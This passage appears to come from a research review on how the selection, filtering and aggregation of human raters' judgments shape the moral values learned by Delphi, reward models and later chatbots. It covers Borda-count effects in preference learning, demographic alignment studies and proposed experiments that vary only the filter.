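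The audit is reasonable evidence that Delphi's values resemble those of its likely raters. It cannot show that filtering or majority voting produced the resemblance, for several reasons:

- There was no second Delphi trained on labels without the filters. If most of the pool was liberal, training on every label would also have favored liberal views.
- None of the source datasets reported its raters' politics. The researchers inferred them from a 2016 study of Mechanical Turk workers in general.
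- Delphi started from a language model that had already learned from other text, including a set of common-sense tasks.
- The public version had received updates to prevent racist and sexist answers, so its answers did not come from the original training alone.

Fraser and colleagues write that averaging labels into one answer "presumably" caused the loss of diverse judgments. Most Social Chemistry rules had only one rater, so the averaging can't have come from a vote on each rule. It could have happened during training, when the model fitted many people's rules at once, but they didn't test this.

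Delphi's answers about abortion illustrate the difficulty. An early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59 percent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent thought it should be illegal. Either answer leaves out the views of a large group of people, and the change between versions shows that a single answer is a poor guide to what the raters believed.

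### Whether a better sample would be enough

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that if Delphi reflects a narrow group of people, recruiting a wider group and filtering less would not solve the main problem. At best, they say, such a model reproduces the judgments that a poll of its raters would have found at the time. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A perfectly representative dataset from those places would contain the prejudice, and a model trained on it could learn it.

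They argue that moral questions differ from estimates because morality has no true answer to check against. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can come close to the true weight, which someone can check on a scale. A moral realist would reject part of this argument, since there could be a moral truth without a scale to measure it. But even a realist should accept that a representative sample does not correct a prejudice that most of the population shares.

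Talat and colleagues also see a conflict between diversity and giving verdicts. A survey should contain conflicting judgments if people disagree, but a system that has to give one verdict cannot agree with all of them. This is a good objection to Delphi's usual output, but it is weaker against a system that reports how many people hold each view, because that system can report a 70/30 split without contradicting itself.

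Reporting the split still doesn't settle what a machine should do. Fraser and colleagues cite the Moral Machine survey, in which most participants preferred that a self-driving car hit overweight people rather than athletes. The survey may accurately record people's opinions, but that is not a good reason to program cars to follow them.

In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, and that Delphi mainly represents educated, white crowdworkers in the United States and is not ready to guide people's decisions. They still defend learning from many people's judgments, partly because it leaves less room for researchers' own values than a list of principles would. This advantage is real but easy to overstate, because someone still has to decide which topics to avoid, which raters qualify and how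 much agreement to require.

Delphi's developers present it as a large-scale version of the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951. But Rawls wanted considered judgments from competent people, and ordinary crowdsourcing meets few of his conditions. Rawls's later work better supports the developers' current position, since they now favor combining crowdsourced judgments with principles that can correct shared prejudices.

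The researchers tested two ways of doing this, the first of which was to add data on neglected topics. They tested whether Delphi affirms human rights for 213 groups of people, and it failed on 1.3 percent of 8,094 prompts, most often for groups defined by wealth or class. They then had workers label 78,131 questions that users had submitted to the public demo, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Training on these labels reduced the failures to 0.7 percent. The model's values changed because the researchers chose more items on certain subjects. However, the workers saw Delphi's existing answers and corrected those they thought wrong, which may have made them more likely to accept an answer.

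The second method combines Delphi's predictions with rules such as "do not kill". The program breaks an event into parts, collects a judgment on each part from Delphi and from the rules, and looks for the most consistent overall verdict. In one example, Delphi alone gives a neutral answer on mass genocide for the greater good, while the combined system condemns it. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percent on a set of deliberately difficult, morally charged questions but fell by 2.0 percent on the Norm Bank. The fall is hard to interpret because the system will match the raters' labels less often whether a rule corrects a prejudice they share or leads to a mistake.

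### Later models compared with raters

Galarnyk and colleagues compared 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 with raters from the Social Chemistry dataset. They used the 400 rules that had 50 raters each, and obtained the raters' demographic details from the dataset's creators. Models and raters both estimated what share of people probably agree with each rule, choosing from five options that ranged from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. The researchers measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

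Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that language models tend to align with younger, wealthier adults. All 11 models were closest to raters under 40, and nine were closest to those aged 18 to 29. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three were closest to the lowest income group.

The age pattern is more convincing than the income pattern. Only 15 of the 100 raters were in the $75,000 to $100,000 group, so about seven or eight of them judged each rule, and one or two people could change the group's most common answer. No model was closest to the highest income group. Agreement among all the raters was also slightly below chance, which makes a group's most common answer an unstable target.

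The wording of the question also had a large effect. Adding a short description of each option raised one small model's average distance from people's answers from 0.77 to 2.56 steps on rules drawn from online confessions. Because the question asked about other people's opinions, the results show whose picture of society the models' answers resemble, not whose moral views. The study did not examine the models' training data, so it can't explain the resemblance.

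A model that matches people's verdicts may not give the same reasons. Machidon and colleagues studied this with 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each of the dataset's five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. For three of the parts, they also chose reasons from a list. The researchers gave seven models the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched these annotators' majority labels on 88 to 89 percent of items.

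The list of reasons for judging a commonsense item to be wrong had ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both sides chose by the number either chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and promises, they share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

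| Reasons compared | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense principles, overlap | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Deontology principles, overlap | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main reason an excuse succeeds or fails, agreement | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Justice reasons, agreement | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

People disagreed considerably with one another about reasons, so the gap between people and models is smaller than it might appear from the figure of 0.350. The second column also includes four weaker models, and the leading three may do better. More strikingly, the leading models gave very similar reasons to one another. People who agreed on the verdicts would have given a wider range of reasons.

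People and models also gave different kinds of reasons. In one item, someone claims not to need cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. The people and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. In the deontology items, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, and models cited it much less. The five raters shared a Central European background, so a different group might have given other reasons. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produces its verdict.

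A clear case of wrongdoing often involves several reasons at once, such as a broken promise that also hurts someone, and a model can label it correctly from the harm alone. If someone breaks a promise to a dead friend and nobody suffers, the two reasons lead to different verdicts, and people are more likely to disagree. A consensus filter tends to discard such items, although they would best show which reason a model had learned.

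### Preference data from people who disagree

Delphi learned from verdicts, but developers also train chatbots on comparisons between answers. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The usual reward model assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

where u is the answer's score. If 70 percent of raters prefer answer a, its score will be about 0.85 higher. A single undecided rater who picked a seven times out of ten would produce the same gap. The model therefore can't distinguish a divided population from one in which everybody has a weak preference.

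In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms the low-income ones a great deal.

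They prove that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. They assume unlimited data, pairs of answers chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Real training meets these conditions only approximately.

For example, suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to read her partner's messages. Seventy percent of raters hold view A and rank the possible answers in the order shown in the table. The other 30 percent hold view B and rank the sympathetic criticism first, followed by the excuse, the encouragement, and the condemnation.

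| Chatbot's answer | First three answers compared | All four compared | All four, with B raters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns her | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Criticizes her with sympathy | 65% | 77% | 67% |
| Excuses her | 15% | 43% | 33% |
| Encourages her to keep reading | Not included | 10% | 0% |

With three answers, the condemnation scores highest. If the developer adds a fourth answer that nobody ranks first, the sympathetic criticism scores highest instead, because every rater prefers it to the new answer while B raters still rank the condemnation last. If an agreement filter has removed the B raters, the condemnation scores highest even with the fourth answer. The chatbot's advice therefore depends on the filter and on which other answers the developer included.

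Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with four answers, the A raters could make the condemnation win by falsely ranking the sympathetic criticism last. A filter that checks only for agreement would not detect this if most raters did it.

As a remedy, they propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that some hidden factor may be dividing the raters. In their main test, one set of raters had chosen the more helpful answers and another had chosen the less harmful ones. The method detected the conflict, and penalizing answers with uncertain scores made the reward model less likely to favor harmful answers to manipulative prompts. However, the two sets of raters had different instructions, so the test does not show how well the method would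 detect two moral outlooks among raters with the same instructions.

### Rater labels, written principles and AI feedback

Machidon and colleagues describe learning from people's preferences as the dominant technical tradition in alignment today. They also discuss Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 that relies more on explicit principles. A language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, and the developer trains on its choices. The original version used these AI judgments to make answers less harmful, but still used people's comparisons to make them more helpful.

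Current models can therefore learn values from raters, written principles, AI feedback and the text used in their initial training. Developers publish too little about the mixture for outsiders to know how much each source contributes. A filter on a moral dataset may therefore affect a current chatbot less directly than it would affect Delphi, which was trained on such data as its main task.

Written principles do not remove the problem of selection. A model applying the principle "respect people's privacy" would probably always condemn the woman who read the messages, as if the B raters had never existed. A principle that requires the model to acknowledge reasonable disagreement could lead to a more balanced answer. In either case, the people who write the principles have more influence than any single rater. If the developer publishes the text, other people can examine and challenge the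 writers' choices more easily, whereas the effect of a rejected qualification test may leave no public record.

AI feedback can also carry over earlier human judgments. The model that compares the answers was trained on people's writing and possibly on previous rater labels, and this training shapes how it interprets words such as "harmful". If its interpretation reflects the views of a narrow group of raters, using the model in place of new raters will repeat those views on a much larger scale.

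Filtering rater labels can influence a model's values through testing, even when developers use few of the labels for training. According to Machidon and colleagues, most evaluations of ethical behavior that work on a large scale compare a model's answers with labels from people. If a filter has removed a minority view from those labels, a model that shares the view will score badly, and a developer may retrain it or choose a different model.

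### Experiments that change only the filter

The most direct test would be to train the same model several times on judgments of the same items, changing only the rule that removes raters or labels. No one seems to have published such an experiment on moral data. *Balancing Quality and Variation* compared several filters on the same raters, but it trained no models on the results and measured only the labels and how well each filter identified careless raters. The simulations in *NUTMEG* kept the raters the same and varied how labels were combined.

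The noise audits by Mokhberian and colleagues did train models on filtered moral data, but they filtered the test data too.

Work on other subjects comes closer to the right design. *HPSCAN* (2023) trained models to group points in scatterplots as people do, using only annotations above a chosen level of agreement. Stricter thresholds left less training data, and the models' results got worse. Higher agreement may therefore not make better training data, though how people group points is a weak guide to moral disagreement.

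*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) compared people's preferences between AI-generated images before and after filtering the raters. Besides checking language and instructions, the researchers excluded raters whose probabilities of preferring X to Y and Y to X added up to more than 1.1, which left 29 of 60 raters. The preferred images stayed the same, but the preferences became stronger. The researchers didn't train a model on either set of preferences. If filtering also strengthened preferences in moral comparisons, a reward model would learn larger gaps between answers from the filtered data, even though the filter never compared one rater's opinions with another's.

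An experiment on moral data would also need to control for the amount of data. If removing a fifth of the raters changes a model's answers, the cause could be whose labels are missing or how many are missing. Training again with a random fifth of the raters removed would help separate these causes, provided that the researchers tested every model on the same unfiltered judgments from other people.
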